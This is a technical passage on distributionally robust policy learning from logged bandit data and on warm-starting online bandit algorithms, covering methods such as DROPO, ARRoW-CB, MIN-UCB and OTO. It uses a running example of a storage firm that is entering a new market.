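The result first appeared in work on classification, where the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved it for every f-divergence set. In practice, people train classifiers on a smooth substitute for this loss. Hu and colleagues show that robust training then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper substitute, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not generally make it more robust to shift.

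The same effect explains why, in Mu and colleagues' experiments, the joint KL method did little better than the ordinary method. The worst case gives all failures the same extra weight, so the ranking of policies does not change. A factored set avoids this because its outer layer uses the average reward in each context, which can take many values.

The proof requires all policies to share the same two reward values. Mu and colleagues note that the voting study by Blanchet and colleagues did not meet this condition, because each letter had its own cost. The voting experiment by Mu and colleagues does not meet it either, but it comes closer because all letters had the same cost.

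Differences in profit have the same effect. Suppose one product sells to 20% of customers at a profit of 1, and another sells to 36% at a profit of 0.5. The first earns more per customer on average, 0.20 compared with 0.18. But at δ = 0.1 its worst-case value is 0.046, compared with 0.079 for the second, so the robust choice is the second product.

### When the mix of contexts matters

If only the mix of contexts can change and the firm may use any policy, the best action in each context is the one with the highest average reward there. That action is best under every mix, so guarding against context shift does not change the policy.

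The customer mix matters when the policy class is restricted. Blanchet and colleagues mention interpretability and fairness as reasons to limit a firm to simple rules, and Mu and colleagues add that the policy may lack a variable that affects the reward. Suppose the storage firm has to make the same offer to everyone. In America, cloud storage earns 0.35 and flash drives earn 0.25, but flash drives do better once younger customers make up less than a third of the market. With a set that allows only context shift, flash drives have the higher worst-case value at any radius above 0.13. At δ = 0.2, their worst-case value is 0.220, against 0.198 for cloud storage. With a joint set, flash drives never have the higher worst-case value here, because the rewards are 0 or 1.

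Allowing every policy is not a practical way around this problem when contexts are continuous. The complexity κ then grows like √n, so the regret bound no longer shrinks. A policy from this unrestricted class could memorize which recorded offers happened to succeed. The firm therefore has to restrict the class to learn from a finite log, and that restriction can make its choice depend on the mix of customers.

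### What the robust choice gained in simulations

Blanchet and colleagues first checked the learning algorithm in a setting where they could calculate the best robust policy exactly. The setting had three actions, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With 5,000 records and δ = 0.2, the learned policy closely resembled the exact one. The exact policy chose the least variable action more often than the ordinary rule did, and the most variable action less often.

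In a second simulation, the true boundaries between the best actions were curved, but the policies were linear. Each context had five variables, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Rewards were again normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, and the propensities were known and lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Blanchet and colleagues trained the robust policy at δ = 0.2 and compared it with an ordinary linear policy and the variance-penalized method POEM. They repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times and calculated worst-case values from 2,500 new test records in which all rewards were visible. At a test radius of 0.2, the averages were:

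| Training records | Ordinary | POEM | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0852 | 0.0621 | 0.0998 |
| 1,000 | 0.1031 | 0.0858 | 0.1120 |
| 1,500 | 0.1093 | 0.0972 | 0.1152 |
| 2,000 | 0.1120 | 0.1013 | 0.1166 |
| 2,500 | 0.1135 | 0.1057 | 0.1170 |

The robust policy has the highest value at every log size, and chance does not explain this, since the standard errors are at most 0.0014. But its lead over the ordinary policy falls from 0.0146 (17%) with 500 records to 0.0035 (3%) with 2,500. At the larger size, the robust policy's score had a standard deviation of about 0.013 across repetitions, so a firm with a single log would hardly notice the difference.

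They also kept the training radius at 0.2 and varied the test radius, using 2,500 training records:

| Test radius | Ordinary | POEM | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2141 | 0.2097 | 0.2164 |
| 0.06 | 0.1783 | 0.1734 | 0.1805 |
| 0.10 | 0.1546 | 0.1497 | 0.1574 |
| 0.20 | 0.1132 | 0.1087 | 0.1170 |
| 0.30 | 0.0840 | 0.0787 | 0.0882 |
| 0.40 | 0.0601 | 0.0543 | 0.0646 |

Training at the wrong radius did little harm here. The robust policy had the higher worst-case value in every comparison, by between 0.0022 and 0.0045. Raising the test radius from 0.02 to 0.4 lowered the ordinary policy's worst-case value by 0.154, so in this problem choosing the robust policy recovers only about 3% of that loss.

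Protection against shift probably doesn't explain the whole lead. In an unchanged environment, no policy could beat one that truly maximized the average reward, yet the robust policy still leads by 0.0023 at a test radius of 0.02. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that their method may also reduce overfitting, which would explain why it helps most when logs are short. If so, a firm could get part of the benefit from a longer log or a better ordinary method.

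A second score, the lowest average reward over 100 randomly perturbed test datasets, is less closely tied to what the robust method maximizes. With 2,500 training records and a test radius of 0.2, the robust policy scored 0.2460 and the ordinary one 0.2437, a gain of about 1%. Larger gains are possible where a slightly worse action has much less variable rewards, but based on these results, a firm has more reason to use the worst-case value to decide whether to launch a policy than to choose which policy to launch.

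### Robustness to a gap between policies

Some methods with "distributionally robust" in their name address a problem other than a shifting environment. *Distributionally Robust Policy Gradient for Offline Contextual Bandits* (2023) presents DROPO, which guards against the gap between the logging policy and the policy under training. Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps that raise its estimated reward. As the policy moves away from the logging policy, fewer records show the rewards of the actions it chooses, and training may favor actions whose rewards the reward model overestimates.

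DROPO therefore estimates rewards conservatively and updates the policy with those estimates. Guo and colleagues evaluate policies with a regression of this kind, whose predictions fall back on a base value where the log has little data. If that value is low, the search is less likely to move toward a rarely tried offer.

This caution concerns what can be learned from the log about the old environment, so DROPO does not protect against changes in customers' preferences. Its convergence guarantee also differs from a regret bound. After T steps, DROPO approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/T. Small changes to the policy no longer help at that point, but it may not be the best policy in the class.

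In experiments on real-world datasets, DROPO was especially effective when the logging policy was heavily biased. A variant, DROPO-exp, improves the policy further when the firm can also collect a limited amount of new data online.

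## How this differs from learning online with a warm start

A policy chosen by its worst-case value stays the same however Europeans respond to it. An online bandit algorithm instead makes an offer to each customer, observes whether that customer buys, and uses the result to choose the next customer's offer.

Such an algorithm has to explore, which means sometimes making an offer that looks worse to learn more about it. A simple way is to make random offers to a small, fixed share of customers. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method scores each offer by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then makes the offer with the highest score. The margin shrinks each time the algorithm tries that offer.

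The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, which is the sum over customers of the difference between the best action's mean reward and the chosen action's mean reward. Cumulative regret compares actions in the actual new market, whereas worst-case regret compares policies by their lowest values over a whole set of markets. The cumulative regret of UCB grows only logarithmically with the number of customers.

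With a warm start, the algorithm begins from a policy or estimates fitted to earlier data. It needs less exploration if the old and new rewards agree, but may start out wrong if they don't.

| | Worst-case evaluation | Online learning with a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A log from the old environment | The same kind of data, plus outcomes from the new environment |
| Decisions | One, before launch | One for each customer |
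| Assumption about the new environment | It lies within the radius | Its rewards are stable, and often also within a known distance of the old ones |
| Guarantee | A lower bound on a policy's average reward | An upper bound on cumulative regret |
| Who bears the cost of mistakes | Customers and the firm, for as long as the policy runs | Mainly the early customers, who receive the exploratory offers |

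### Choosing how far to trust the old data

*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) studies old data that contain more information than a log. For example, an editor might rate every article for a given reader, while the website later observes only how long the reader spends on the article it displays. Editors and readers may disagree about which article is best. Both sources have the same distribution of contexts, so the only mismatch is a reward shift.

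Their algorithm, ARRoW-CB, gives the online data a weight λ and the old data a weight 1 − λ. It works with costs instead of rewards:

1. With a small probability, choose a random action. Otherwise, follow one of the policies learned so far under the current λ.
2. Estimate the cost of every action by inverse propensity scoring.
3. For each λ in a short list, find the policy that minimizes λ times the total estimated online cost plus (1 − λ) times the total cost in the old data.
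4. For the next customer, use the λ whose policies have had the lowest estimated online cost so far.

Step 4 always tests a policy on a customer who was not in its training data, so a policy trained on misleading old data shows high online costs. The λ values include 0, which uses only the old data, and 1, which uses only the online data. Most of the eight values in the main version are close to zero, because an old example shows the cost of every action. With two actions and random choices for 1.25% of customers, one old example counts as much as 160 online customers in the analysis.

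The regret is close to what the best λ in the list would have achieved, plus the cost of exploring and of finding that λ. The cost of finding it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Since the list includes λ = 1, misleading old data can do only limited harm. If the share of random choices shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of customers, total regret grows at most like n^(2/3). (The paper prints the exponent as −2/3, which does not give this rate.)

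The experiments used 524 classification datasets. Between 0.5% and 4% of each dataset served as the warm start and between 11.5% and 92% as online data. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the old labels in three ways, each with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and also included a version with correct labels. Across these ten conditions, ARRoW-CB with eight weights had the best overall distribution of errors. Its rank depended on the quality of the old labels:

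- With correct labels, a policy trained only on the old data did best, and ARRoW-CB came second.
- When a quarter of the labels moved to the next class in a fixed cycle, ARRoW-CB beat every other method.
- When all labels moved, ignoring the old data was best. ARRoW-CB was slightly worse, and the gap narrowed when random choices rose from 1.25% to 10%.

The version that used only the weights 0 and 1 did worse than the version that used eight weights, so giving the old data partial weight helped. The absolute errors are probably too low for all the learning methods, because Zhang and colleagues picked each method's learning rate after seeing which gave the lowest average cost.

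### How more old data can make learning slower

Zhang and colleagues also show what can happen when a UCB algorithm treats old data as if they came from the new market. Suppose offer A earns exactly 0.5 in both markets, while offer B earned 0.4 in the old market and earns 0.6 in the new one. The algorithm has n old examples of each offer and gives each offer the score

average reward + 2√( ln t / number of examples )

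where t counts the new customers. Until the algorithm makes offer B, its score is 0.4 + 2√(ln t / n). The score of A is always above 0.5, so the algorithm can't choose B until 2√(ln t / n) reaches 0.1. This requires t to be at least exp(n/400), which is exponential in the amount of old data. For a general gap g between the offers in the old data, the minimum is exp(ng²/4).

The actual wait is longer, because A also has a margin that takes time to shrink:

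| Old examples of each offer | exp(n/400) | Customers before the first offer of B | Reward lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 680 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 148 | 21,500 | 2,150 |
| 4,000 | 22,000 | 320,000 | 32,000 |

Without old data, the same algorithm would lose at most about 510 over 320,000 customers. It could choose A only while A's margin was at least 0.1, so it would choose A fewer than 400 ln t times.

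The old data increase the algorithm's confidence that B earns 0.4, and it makes no offers that could correct this estimate. Adding random offers is not enough if the algorithm still gives old and new data equal weight. With 4,000 old examples, B's average overtakes A's only after 4,000 new trials of B. If 1.25% of customers get a random offer and half of those get B, this takes 640,000 customers. The exponential bound applies to this particular algorithm. ARRoW-CB avoids the problem by changing the weight of the old data.

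### Assuming a limit on the bias

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that without outside knowledge of how the old and new rewards differ, no algorithm can both beat ordinary UCB when the rewards agree and match it when they don't, even with unlimited old data. To beat UCB when the rewards agree, an algorithm must make fewer offers that look inferior. But it needs to make those offers to discover that one of them has become the best, so it loses more than UCB would in some other market with identical old data.

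Cheung and Lyu therefore assume a known bound b on how far each action's mean reward may have moved. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, gives each action two scores:

Online score: r̄_new + √(2ℓ/N)

Pooled score: (N r̄_new + m r̄_old)/(N + m) + √(2ℓ/(N + m)) + b·m/(N + m)

Here N is the number of new trials of the action, m the number of old ones, r̄ the average reward and ℓ a slowly growing logarithm. The last term of the pooled score allows for the bias. If b is correct, both scores are very likely above the true mean, so the algorithm can use the smaller one.

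The saving depends on ω = b + (old mean − new mean). For an action that earns g less than the best one, each old record replaces (1 − ω/g)² new trials in the regret bound, or none if ω is at least g. Suppose 50% of younger Europeans buy cloud storage and 20% buy a flash drive, as in America. Then g is 0.3 for the flash drive, and ω equals b because the old and new means are equal. Each old record of a flash drive offer replaces 0.44 of a new trial if b is 0.1, and none if b is 0.3. If an inferior action's old mean is lower than its new mean, the saving is larger because the old records help rule the action out.

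In simulations with four actions, MIN-UCB did well when b was small. When b was large, it performed like ordinary UCB, whereas methods that always used the old data did worse.

A single limit on the bias can be too crude when contexts matter. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, let the permitted bias differ between combinations of features. For example, a firm might expect the effect of income to carry over to Europe, but not the effect of attitudes to privacy. The researchers prove that with only one overall limit, a learner can have high regret even if it knows the old market perfectly, because it can't tell from the limit whether the change affects the choice between actions.

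They also estimate the permitted bias from the data as outcomes arrive. The estimate includes the uncertainty of the online data, so it is wide at the start, when old data would help most. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, give another method that does not need a known bound on the bias. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary online pricing has a regret of about 100 after 10,000 customers. One setting of their method lowers this to 10 if the bias is small enough, but allows up to 1,000 otherwise.

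Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each action and chooses the action with the highest draw, needs a different safeguard because the smaller of two draws can be too low for the best action. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median of an online draw, a pooled draw and the online average, so an extreme pooled draw has little effect. The method still needs a bound on the bias. In their experiments it clearly outperformed UCB methods, especially when the old data contained many records of the best action.

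No method is best for every warm start. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a rule that weighs expected regret against the information gained, in a linear problem with 200 online steps. The paper reports that this rule beat UCB, Thompson sampling and a purely greedy method when the warm start was strongly biased, but UCB did best when the warm start was accurate.

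### The bias bound and the radius

Cheung and Lyu compare their bias bound b to the radius δ that Blanchet and colleagues place on the new environment. The analyst has to supply either one from outside the log. The radius δ limits the change in a whole distribution, while b limits the change in each action's mean. A bias bound also gives a lower bound on the target policy's value on day one. If no purchase rate moves by more than 0.1 and the age mix stays the same, the storage firm's target policy earns at least 0.35.

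Setting δ or b too high is safe but gives up information. The worst-case value falls to zero when δ is too high, and MIN-UCB turns into ordinary UCB when b is too high. If δ is too low, the policy may earn less than its supposed minimum. If b is too low, MIN-UCB may never find the best action.

Online outcomes sometimes show that a bias bound is too low. Suppose the firm sets b = 0.1, so it expects at least 50% of younger Europeans to buy cloud storage and at most 30% to buy a flash drive. MIN-UCB then starts by offering them almost only cloud storage. If just 20% buy it, the sales figures soon contradict the bound, and the algorithm begins to offer flash drives. But if 55% buy cloud storage and 90% would buy a flash drive, the cloud storage sales are consistent with the bound, so the algorithm keeps offering almost only cloud storage. To verify a small bias bound for every action, the firm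 would have to do the exploration that the bound was meant to avoid.

### The storage firm enters Europe

Suppose the American log is long enough to make sampling error negligible, and the firm is considering two plans for Europe. The first is to keep the target policy, which has a worst-case value of 0.235 at δ = 0.1. The second is a simple warm start. The firm begins with the same policy but makes the other offer to a random 10% of each age group. After 1,000 customers, it stops testing and gives each group the offer that sold better in it.

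Half of all customers are younger, 10% of older customers buy cloud storage, and the other purchase rates could be any of these:

| Market | Younger, cloud | Younger, flash | Older, flash | Value of target policy | Value of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Large shift | 20% | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Beyond the bound | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

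On day one, the firm can't tell these markets apart. Worst-case evaluation gives it a minimum average of 0.235 for the target policy, assuming the shift is within the radius. This minimum is wrong in the third market but holds in the first two, even though the second, the earlier example of swapped purchase rates, is outside the set as a whole.

A regret guarantee is of little use at the start of deployment. Suppose two offers have purchase rates that differ by 0.4. Showing all of the first 1,000 customers the worse offer would lose 400 sales on average, but Cheung and Lyu's explicit bound for learning without old data allows a loss of about 2,400. The bound is informative only for much longer periods.

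The expected sales are:

| Market | Fixed policy, first 1,000 | Warm start, first 1,000 | Fixed policy, next 1,000 | Warm start, next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 400 | 375 | 400 | 400 |
| Large shift | 250 | 260 | 250 | 450 |
| Beyond the bound | 100 | 125 | 100 | 350 |

The later figures assume that the firm identifies the better offer, which is very likely because the relevant differences are at least four standard errors.

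With a small shift, the firm loses 25 sales by testing and keeps the same policy. In the third market, a firm that keeps its policy fixed can still tell that something is wrong, because 100 sales is far below the bound of 235. The large shift is harder to notice because 250 sales is consistent with the bound. A firm that monitors only its own sales sees no reason to change its policy, although another policy would make 450 sales.

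### The case for each approach

Blanchet and colleagues call a cold start in a new market "both wasteful and risky." It wastes what the firm knows from America, and poor early offers may damage the firm's reputation and drive away customers who would have provided more data. If the storage firm chose offers by coin flip for the first 1,000 customers, it would make 275 sales after a small shift, compared with 400 for the fixed policy. After the large shift it would make 300, more than either plan in the table, so American experience is not always an advantage.

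Online learning also needs outcomes that arrive quickly. A bank that sets interest rates on home loans may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it will have made many more loans by then. In such cases, worst-case evaluation is more useful because it needs no new outcomes.

The main argument against a fixed robust policy is that its losses continue for as long as it is in use. After the large shift, the storage firm loses 200 sales for every 1,000 customers. A larger radius would not help, because when rewards are 0 or 1, it would lower the bounds without changing which policy has the highest one.

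### Starting with a robust policy and updating it

The firm can combine the two approaches by launching the policy with the best worst-case value, testing alternatives on a small share of customers and updating the policy as results arrive. If a randomly chosen 10% of customers get other offers, the expected average reward is at least 0.9 × 0.235 = 0.21 in every environment in the set, because the reward from a test offer can't be negative. This minimum no longer applies once the firm changes the policy, and the firm then has to rely on the European results.

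*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) analyzes a similar transition without shift or context. When there is little time to learn, choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound works better because it avoids actions that the log covers poorly. Over a longer period, UCB does better because it explores those actions.

Their algorithm, OTO, uses an exploration budget to switch between the two rules. The budget measures how far the rewards the algorithm can count on exceed a cautious benchmark based on the old data. OTO follows UCB when the budget is positive and the cautious rule otherwise. A tuning parameter sets how much loss the budget allows. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO limits regret against both the logging policy and the best action, and that it performs nearly as well as the better of the two rules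 in many cases.

The protection against early losses can still be weak. Suppose the storage firm's log contains 900 flash drive offers and 100 cloud offers, and the firm uses OTO for 1,000 new customers with a tuning parameter of 0.1. With 95% probability, OTO's average reward is at most 0.21 below the logging policy's, which is only 0.26.

The proof also requires the old and new rewards to have the same distribution. Under a shift, a lower confidence bound from the American log may be far above what an offer earns in Europe, and the budget would then permit too much exploration. MIN-UCB allows for a shift, but it is optimistic from the first customer and doesn't guarantee a minimum reward for early customers. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that online learning could complement an initial robust policy, but they leave the question to future work. None of these papers proves that one procedure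 can both guarantee a minimum reward for early customers in every environment in an uncertainty set and keep regret low later.
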